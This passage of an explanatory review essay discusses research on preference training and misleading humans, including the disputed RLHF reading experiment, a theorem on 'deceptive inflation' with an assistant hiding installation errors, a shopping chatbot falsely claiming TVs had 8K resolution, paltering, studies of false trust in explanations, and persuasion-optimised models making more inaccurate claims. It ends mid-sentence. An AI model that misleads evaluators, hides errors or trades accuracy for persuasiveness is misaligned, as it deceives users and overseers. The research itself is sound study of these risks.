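The re-examination has larger gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept more wrong answers from the retrained model. They also did not retrain with the reward model based on verdicts about arguments, although the 24.1-point figure comes from that setting. They see no reason why that setting would avoid the problem, since its reward model was not given the story either.

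They looked at the programming task without rerunning its training. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in the LessWrong version of their article, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result. The 18.3-point rise is therefore better supported than the 24.1-point one.

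Without the story, the model had no way of knowing the right answer to most of the reading questions, and it learned to argue well for a guess. This is closer to bluffing than to lying, whereas "mislead" suggests that the model knows the right answer and argues for the other one.

### The reply from Wen's team

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original researchers say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, which was meant to imitate flawed supervision. They withheld the passage because "within a limited time, real humans cannot check long reference articles". They did not instruct the model to deceive or explicitly reward deception. They also say that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may well have the same problem.

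Their own study supports the point about human judges, who had little more information about the story than a reward model that isn't given it. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the judges had three. Even before the reinforcement learning, they were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions, while guessing would have made them wrong on 50%.

Chandna and colleagues object that in earlier experiments, judges who couldn't read the story had other help, such as a tool that confirmed quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer. Without such help, the reward model could judge only how convincing an argument sounded.

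The reply is weaker when applied to the model being trained. A judge's lack of time is no reason to hide nine-tenths of the story from the model that has to answer. Anyone who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would normally give it the documents. If they couldn't, they would want it to respond that it didn't have enough information.

The paper described its training as standard and innocuous, and contrasted it with studies that use rewards designed to be exploited. The reply calls the work a "model organism", meaning something researchers build to study a problem. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post complains that later papers have cited the result as a natural example. The reading experiment provides evidence of what training can do when neither the judge nor the model has the facts. It provides little evidence of how often that happens in commercial training, where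 the model usually has the document.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings.

### Why a judge without the facts rewards plausibility

Suppose a judge sees a text $x$, made up of a question, an answer and an argument, and has to give a probability that the answer is correct. It learns from many examples labelled right or wrong. If texts like $x$ are right a fraction $f$ of the time, giving them the score $s$ costs the judge on average

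$$-f \ln s - (1-f)\ln(1-s),$$

which is smallest when $s = f$. So the best the judge can do is to learn the frequency

$$q(x) = P_0(\text{correct} \mid x),$$

where the subscript marks that this is the frequency among the texts it learned from. Nothing is wrong with the judge so far. On texts of that kind, its scores are right on average.

Training then adjusts a model to produce texts with high scores. If the trained model writes text $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, its average score and its true accuracy are

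$$\text{score} = \sum_x \pi(x)\, q(x), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sum_x \pi(x)\, P_\pi(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

The two sums differ only in the last factor. How often texts that look the same are right depends on how the writer produced them. If they were right equally often whoever wrote them, a higher score would mean higher accuracy, and optimising for the score would be harmless.

In an invented example, a judge is trained on 200 arguments about stories, written by people who had mostly read them. Half the arguments contain quotations, and 80% of those are right, compared with 50% of the rest. The judge can't see the stories, so it learns to give an argument an 80% chance of being right if it contains quotations and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The model trained next hasn't read the stories either and can only guess between two answers.

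| Who wrote the argument | Judge's score | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| People, with quotations | 80% | 80% |
| People, without quotations | 50% | 50% |
| The model before training, guessing without quotations | 50% | 50% |
| The model after training, guessing with quotations | 80% | 50% |

The model's score has risen by 30 points, but its accuracy hasn't changed. Anyone watching only the score would think training had gone well.

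In the human arguments, a quotation was evidence that the argument was right, because people who knew the answer could usually quote the passage that gave it. Quotations were about twice as common in right arguments (80 of 130, or 62%) as in wrong ones (20 of 70, or 29%). Once the model adds quotations to every argument, the figure is 100% for both, and a quotation is no longer evidence that an argument is right.

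The judge also gives the model no incentive to find the right answer. A second model that read each story carefully, was right 90% of the time, and quoted the relevant passage would get the same 80% as a model that bluffs, and bluffing is easier to learn.

Retraining the judge on the new arguments would help for a while. Quotations from this model are right only half the time, so the judge would learn to stop rewarding them. The model could then learn to use some other feature that still raised its score, such as exact dates or a measured tone. Raters and reward models were already known to favour cues like these, but even an unbiased judge that has learned the frequencies perfectly can be exploited in this way.

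If the judge can see the story and rewards only quotations that are really there, training on this reward can make the model more accurate. Suppose a story contains a passage that seems to support the right answer 90% of the time and, independently, one that seems to support the wrong answer 20% of the time. A model that can read the story does best by choosing whichever answer it can find support for. Only the right answer has support in 72% of cases, and only the wrong one does in 2%. In the other 26%, both answers or neither have support, so the model has to guess. It will be right 72% + 13% = 85% of the time. It will still sometimes support a wrong answer with a real quotation, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

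This argument doesn't apply when a judge can check a text using only what it contains. A judge who can add will correctly score the claim that 36 + 59 is 95, regardless of who wrote it or why, and however hard a model has trained to please. A judge's approval can differ from correctness only where correctness depends on something the judge can't see, doesn't have time to look up or isn't able to follow. The programming task is an example, because running two easy tests shows only how a program behaves on easy inputs.

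### A proof, and models that did know the facts

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version. In their model, an evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and rates the system accordingly. Standard preference training then favours the behaviour that looks best to that evaluator. If a different behaviour is actually best, and the same events always look the same to the evaluator, the system must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes the evaluator overrate it by more than they would have overrated the best behaviour. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated.

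They illustrate inflation with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. When the log shows no message about a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely enough, attempting the installation with errors hidden gets the best average rating, because a success still shows up as a success and a failure looks like no attempt. In the researchers' simulations, the assistant switched between hiding errors and reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

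Overjustification is a less obvious risk for explanations. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan what to do next. The meeting is worse even though the supervisor is better informed. A model could similarly devote so much of an answer to justification that the answer became less useful, even if nothing in it was false.

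The gap between looking good and being good disappears when the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. In the invented example, a judge who knew that the model attaches quotations to guesses would give every argument 50%. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and someone reading a chatbot's answer is far from meeting these conditions.

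*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated shopping to test how a real model behaves when it does have the facts, which neither the theorem nor the invented example shows. A chatbot with a table of three products and their features advised a customer who couldn't see the table. The customer, played by a larger language model, decided what to buy and rated the advice. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price.

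As the chatbot trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, the trained chatbot said that two of the three televisions had it, when none did. The chatbot had the full text, including the correct answer, which answers one of the main objections to the reading experiment. But the raters were simulated, and the chatbot was again the old Llama 2 7B. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also gave the trained model the facts. They used the same collection of stories as the reading experiment and a judge who could see only quotations, and found that training a model to argue unopposed for an assigned answer did not make the judge more accurate.

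*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how preference training changes a model's wording. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In the shopping task, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering is especially hard to catch by checking claims one at a time, since each claim may be true.

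Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the rating. The simulated customer now learned something about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the television had the feature they wanted, before rating the advice. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. In a separate study, people who used the chatbot trained this way made better choices and were more satisfied.

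A language model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that this doesn't bring the problem back, even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by describing a television well, but the description doesn't affect whether the television has the right screen.

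## Readers deciding whether a model's answer is right

Most readers have to decide whether to believe a model's answer from only the answer and its explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people make this judgment. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely have solved the problems themselves.

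Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged which were right. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. R1 is usually right more than half the time, but if nearly all the answers had been right, participants who trusted every one would have appeared to have good judgement.

There were five groups of 25 people:

- The first saw only the answer.
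- The second also saw the reasoning trace that R1 had written before answering.
- The third saw a summary of the trace by another model, which is close to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.
- The fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it afterwards.
- The fifth saw V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | $d'$ |
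|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.4 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

The last column, which measures how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, follows from the two acceptance rates.

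Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped. The acceptance rates don't fit that description well, because explanations that only persuaded would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who read the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4.

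Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% for readers who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the four groups who also saw explanations. Yet they write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the answer-only group had the highest false trust and suggest that these readers knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but if so, the explanations must have made up for some of what readers in the other groups didn't know.

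### How much 125 people can show

The experiment is too small to show whether the explanations helped readers a fair amount or not at all. Each group made about 200 judgements, so every $d'$ in the table is uncertain by roughly 0.35 in either direction. Across the four groups with explanations, 59.1% of judgements were correct, 6 points more than with the answer alone, but the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points.

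In their significance tests, Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against the answer. They never tested whether a trace or a one-sided explanation differed from the answer alone, the comparison their main conclusion depends on. Of the twelve tests on readers' judgements, two were significant. Readers judged more accurately when they saw both sides than when they saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than with both sides (p = 0.017).

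Even those two results are uncertain. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, the gain in accuracy from seeing both sides was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so it could be zero. The regression that produced the p-values also has narrower intervals than you would normally get from 200 judgements per group. In that regression, readers who saw the trace and readers who saw both sides were almost equally accurate, so if seeing both sides improved accuracy over seeing only the answer, seeing the trace very likely did too.

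Which explanation helps readers most also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose R1 had been right 90% of the time and readers had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. They would have judged 59% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 66% with arguments for and against, 71% with the one-sided explanation and 72% with the trace. Once the model is right more than about 64% of the time, the one-sided explanation leads to more correct judgments than the arguments for and against, because its readers accept more answers. They would still accept 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% for readers who had seen both sides. Readers would probably also trust a model more if it were usually right, so these figures are only a rough guide.

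### Readers who knew the answer and readers who didn't

Before each answer appeared, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who claimed to know the answer gave their own first. The table shows how often each group correctly judged whether R1's answer was right.

| The reader's view of the problem | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
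| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it, given time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Readers who knew the answer did best without an explanation, perhaps because they only had to compare R1's answer with their own. The other readers did no better than guessing when they saw only the answer, and did better with every kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues recommend showing unsure readers arguments on both sides. That fits the middle row, but readers who could not solve the problem did slightly better with the trace. Dividing 200 judgements into three leaves small groups, so the differences between kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance.

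It may seem odd that people who couldn't solve a problem gained anything from reading a solution they had no way to look up. But following a solution is easier than finding one. One problem in the experiment asked for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx.$$

The trick is to add the values at $x$ and $-x$. The fractions $1/(1+e^x)$ and $1/(1+e^{-x})$ add up to 1, so the denominator disappears and leaves $x^2\cos x$, which a student can integrate by a standard method. Few high-school graduates would think of this, but anyone with a calculator can check the sum at $x = 1$, where the fractions are about 0.27 and 0.73. An explanation that contains such a step gives readers something to test, but a $d'$ of 0.4 to 0.6 suggests that most of them either didn't test it or couldn't get far.

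### Feeling helped

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations (83.0% of responses) and least often for R1's own traces (56.5%). A different model had written the one-sided explanations without access to R1's reasoning, so they could have described that reasoning faithfully only by luck.

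These ratings also offer something that Trout's examples from the history of science could not, a count of how often explanations produce a feeling of understanding when the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues don't give this count, but it follows from the figures they publish. When readers called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, 43.9% of the accepted answers were wrong, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. So 38% of the answers were wrong and accepted and 49% were right and accepted. The remaining correct judgements, 7% of the total, must have been wrong answers that readers rejected. That makes 45% of the answers wrong and 55% right. Doing the same for the other responses gives these rates:

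| Explanation | Readers felt helped when the answer was right | Readers felt helped when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% |
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Arguments for and against | 76% | 69% |

Readers' finding a one-sided explanation helpful was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Finding a trace helpful was slightly better evidence, but readers behaved as though it were very good evidence. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Some readers may have called a trace helpful only after deciding that the answer was right.

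The counts are of right and wrong answers rather than sound and unsound explanations, so they don't test Trout's claim directly. But they do show that a pleasant feeling of understanding can be weak evidence that an answer is right when a fluent model writes the explanation.

### Both sides at once

Readers who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as readers who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. A warning that made readers more suspicious overall would have lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

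V3 was told to give reasons against every answer, including correct ones. R1's answer to the integral above was right, and V3 listed mistakes that somebody might have made without pointing to any in the solution. It wrote that the symmetry "might be misapplied", and that a person might get −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation, which would lead to one of the other options. When an answer is wrong, V3 at least has a chance of finding the wrong step, and a reader could notice that the objection is about something in the solution. This may be why showing both sides helped, but the experiment didn't test it. The explanation would be wrong if V3 could find equally specific faults in correct answers, or if it missed the real fault in a wrong answer because it shared R1's misunderstanding.

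Palod and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which people used a language model to help check whether claims were true. According to the paper's title, models help "except when they are convincingly wrong".

### Length, and saying "I am not sure"

The exam problems came with several kinds of explanation, which differed in both length and content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length and expressed confidence separately. Across their main experiments, 301 people read answers from three models to trivia questions and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

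The researchers also extracted the model's own confidence, which readers never saw. For a multiple-choice question this is the probability that the model gives to the letter it chooses, compared with the other letters. They then scored readers and models in two ways. One score is the calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|,$$

which sorts the $N$ estimates into bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. If readers give 100 answers a 90% chance and only 60 are right, that bin has an error of 0.3. The other score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means guessing. A reader can do well on one score and badly on the other. Someone who says 50% every time, about a model that is right half the time,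 is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any answer from any other.

With ordinary explanations, readers gave the right answer a higher estimate than the wrong one about 59–60% of the time. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. If the estimates roughly follow bell curves, those figures correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.3 for the readers, similar to the exam results, and about 1 for the models. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

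In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) with three lengths (long, short or a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]"). For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34 and the bare statements 9.

A hundred extra words of reasons made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave the right answer a higher estimate than the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

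The extra words were not always good reasons, either. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. Telling GPT-3.5 how sure to sound changed the physics in its explanation. In the short, confident version, it claimed that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false, because collisions conserve momentum. In the long, unsure version, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together.

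Readers gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the model said it was less sure. This helps only if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong, so the researchers simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They chose two confidence cut-offs, a lower one below which the model should say "not sure" and a higher one below which it should say "somewhat sure". They then kept only the estimates from readers who had seen the matching version. Calibration and discrimination both improved among these estimates, and the exact cut-offs made little difference.

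The simulation discards data instead of testing new readers, and it relies on the model's probabilities being informative. It also requires hedged answers, which preference training tends to discourage because reward models give them lower scores.

Matching the model's wording to its confidence told people which answers were doubtful but did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A reader who learns that option C is probably wrong still has to choose between A, B and D, which is hard without knowing the subject. Outside an experiment, the reader could look up the answer or ask somebody, so the warning would be more useful.

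A general warning about a chatbot seems to reduce readers' trust less than doubt about a particular answer. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also saw a disclaimer about the uncertain quality of the chatbot's training data. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Such a disclaimer applies equally to everything the chatbot writes, so even a reader who took it seriously would not know which claims to doubt.

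### Chatty, polite and wrong

Conversational style is even less connected to correctness than length is. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether it makes people believe false health information. They told 477 people that the study was a test of a new health assistant, and each person sent it one question from a list. The assistant always gave false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. For example, it claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

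People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty reply makes the "negative machine heuristic" less likely to come to mind. This is the belief that machines are mechanical and have no judgement or feel for people. The result agrees with the title of an earlier experimental paper by Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*.

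Everything the assistant wrote was false, so the experiment measured only how often people believed false statements. It can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at spotting errors or just more trusting of everything.

Politeness has the opposite effect, according to the title of Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin's *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. In their experiment, people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help. The two results may both be right, since politeness differs from chattiness and quiz questions differ from health claims. But it isn't safe to assume that a friendly manner always makes readers more gullible.

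Liao and Sundar also showed one group of participants a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the reply, and a third had to click it before continuing. The rest saw neither the icon nor the button. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

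People who chose to click may have been suspicious already, but that can't explain an effect on people who had no choice. The button also gave people information from outside the chatbot's reply, which no change of style could do. A reward model given the story had the same advantage over one that wasn't.

### Explanations with nothing in them to check

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations did not improve readers' decisions, even though readers had all the facts that the model had. The experiment gave 320 people short profiles of real individuals. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. A typical student was 17, studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and wanted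 to go to university.

All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70–75% of the time. One group in each task saw only the prediction, and the others also got an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, although people followed the model's prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. With a model that is right 70% of the time, following it more often should improve accuracy. If people had followed both its right and its wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by 4 points, because they would have gained 7 from the right predictions and lost 3 from the wrong ones. In a follow-up analysis they had not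 planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, which would cancel the gain. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that people would rely on the model more as the language of its explanations grew more persuasive. Instead, reliance was highest with the neutral explanations and fell with the extreme ones, which were full of exaggeration. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations. Exaggeration seems to put readers on their guard in a way that a plain, reasonable tone doesn't.

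An explanation of a prediction like this does little to help the reader judge it. The reader can already see how many hours the student studies, so a paragraph that mentions them adds emphasis but no new facts. The reader also has no step to verify, because studying for five to ten hours a week doesn't settle whether someone will pass. In the explanation of the integral, the reader could check whether each step was valid.

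### What the useful explanations had in common

In 2024 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and that they help only when they let the person verify the answer. The experiments here fit that argument fairly well, but the benefit also depends on what readers already know. Those who stand to gain know enough about the subject to follow the explanation but don't already know the answer, as was the case for many of the exam participants.

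Some kinds of help don't require readers to follow the reasoning. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) with general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources or contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against its sources and treat a contradiction as a warning sign, though training can remove such signs, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

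Knowing how sure a model is can also improve people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which people decided better when they saw a prediction with a measure of its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. This seems to conflict with Steyvers' result, where matching expressions of doubt more closely to the model's confidence didn't make people's answers more accurate. The number of options may explain the difference. If the model predicts whether a student will pass or fail, a reader who rejects a doubtful "pass" has only one alternative and needs no further knowledge to choose it, but a reader who rejects one of four options still has to choose among three.

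Explanations have also helped in more practical tasks. In a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms, which Marusich and colleagues mention as an exception to the usual finding that they don't help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake, then discussed their judgements with an AI system. They did 21% better on average during the assisted sessions. Each time, they also judged new items without help, and by the fourth week their unassisted performance had fallen by 15.3%.

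## Political arguments tuned to change minds

Developers usually train a model to give answers that people like. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead tried selecting a model's replies for how much they would change someone's mind. They ran three experiments in the UK with 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Nineteen models argued for 707 political positions, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

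Each participant rated a position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the position again. One position was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The researchers told the model to win the person over without revealing this goal. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points, measured against the final ratings of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

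These experiments can show what happens to the accuracy of a model's claims when somebody makes the model more persuasive. They can't produce a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because questions such as whether a country should adopt net zero have no established correct answer.

### Picking the reply most likely to change a mind

An ordinary reward model predicts which answer a rater will prefer. Hackenburg and colleagues built one that predicts a change of opinion, as follows:

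1. They took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, each with the person's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, after the second, and so on, to get many unfinished conversations.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also learned to predict other things, such as the person's next message, which helped to keep it from fitting its examples too closely.
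4. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote several candidate replies to every message, 12 in one experiment and 20 in the other. The participant saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect.

If $h$ is the conversation so far and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the candidates, the participant receives

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \hat\Delta(h, y_i),$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in opinion. This is called best-of-$k$ selection, and it leaves the model that writes the replies unchanged. How much it helps depends on how different the candidates are and how good the predictions are. If both the real effects and the predictions follow bell curves, the average gain from one choice is

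$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the candidates' real effects, $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real effects, and $m_k$ is how far the best of $k$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. That is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so eight more candidates add only about 15% to the gain.

The selection added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 in open models that the researchers had tuned for general conversation. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would make $\sigma$ small and give the reward model only similar replies to choose from.

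On the open models, selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model scored only the expected change in the reader's opinion, so a false claim scored as well as a true one that was expected to be equally persuasive. Other changes to the models also affected accuracy, though not always in the same direction.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
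|---|---|---|
| Open models, best of 12 replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models, trained to imitate the most persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Open models, ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The third row is an exception to the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, since larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation improved accuracy without affecting persuasion, probably because many of the examples came from GPT-4o, which made fewer errors than the open models. A developer who selects only for persuasion still has no reason to expect accuracy to improve too.

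The GPT-4o comparison is the most troubling because the researchers didn't train either version. OpenAI changed something between August and March that made the model much more persuasive and much less accurate, and nobody outside the company knows what.

### Asking for facts

The researchers also gave the models different instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or listen carefully before arguing. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The instructions to appeal to moral values and to listen first did worse than the basic one. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

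When instructed to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The instruction was to "cite specific studies and expert opinions", and it included no request for false claims.

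Across the experiments, the number of claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it would be. Hackenburg and colleagues call this number "information density", although it counts claims per conversation and includes false ones. When they compared instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In a wider analysis, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between combinations of model, instruction and training. This figure doesn't measure how much of any one person's change of mind was due to facts.

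The team then looked for the most persuasive combination of everything they had tried. They used a statistical model to predict, from the rest of the data, which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, then measured how persuasive those conversations had actually been.

| | Average conversation | 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
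| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Accurate claims (approximate) | 4.7 | 16 |
| Inaccurate claims (approximate) | 0.9 | 7 |

Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint gave slightly different figures of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which come to 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones. The last two rows are products of two averages, so they are only rough estimates.

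A person in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore read more than three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. About a third of the roughly 17 extra claims were inaccurate. At 0.3 points each, 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points of persuasion.

A version of GPT-4o with web search fact-checked the claims, and those it scored at 50 or less out of 100 counted as inaccurate. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (correlation 0.84), but the sample came from only one of the models. The instruction to use evidence also asked for little-known facts, which are harder to confirm, so part of the fall in accuracy may reflect true claims that the checker could not confirm.

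Asking models for evidence doesn't make all of them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to seven newer models, which argued with Americans about the minimum wage and about college fees for illegal immigrants. Across two experiments with 19,145 participants, they found no overall benefit. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the instruction, though the differences could be due to chance, and OpenAI's models did worse. GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

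Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how prominent sources and numbers were in 4,790 conversations, and found no link between their prominence and how far people's opinions moved. This differs from counting claims, since a conversation can contain many claims without sources or numbers. Calls to action, such as asking the person to sign a petition, had the strongest link to opinion change. The opinion change may have led to the calls to action, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded. So the link between claims and persuasion is well supported for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but a developer can't rely on one instruction to produce it.

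### Do the false claims do the persuading?

The most persuasive conversations contained the most false claims, but that doesn't mean people found the false claims convincing. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model trying to make 25 claims instead of 5 may run out of good ones and start making false ones.

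To test whether made-up information is more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large model Llama 3.1 405B to use it. The model's persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary instruction to use evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.74 to +0.28 points, so telling the model to make things up is unlikely to make it much more persuasive.

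But the test was weak, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40. Telling this model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, but the result leaves open what effect a much larger increase in inaccurate claims would have.

A second analysis used all the combinations of model, instruction and training. It fitted the equation

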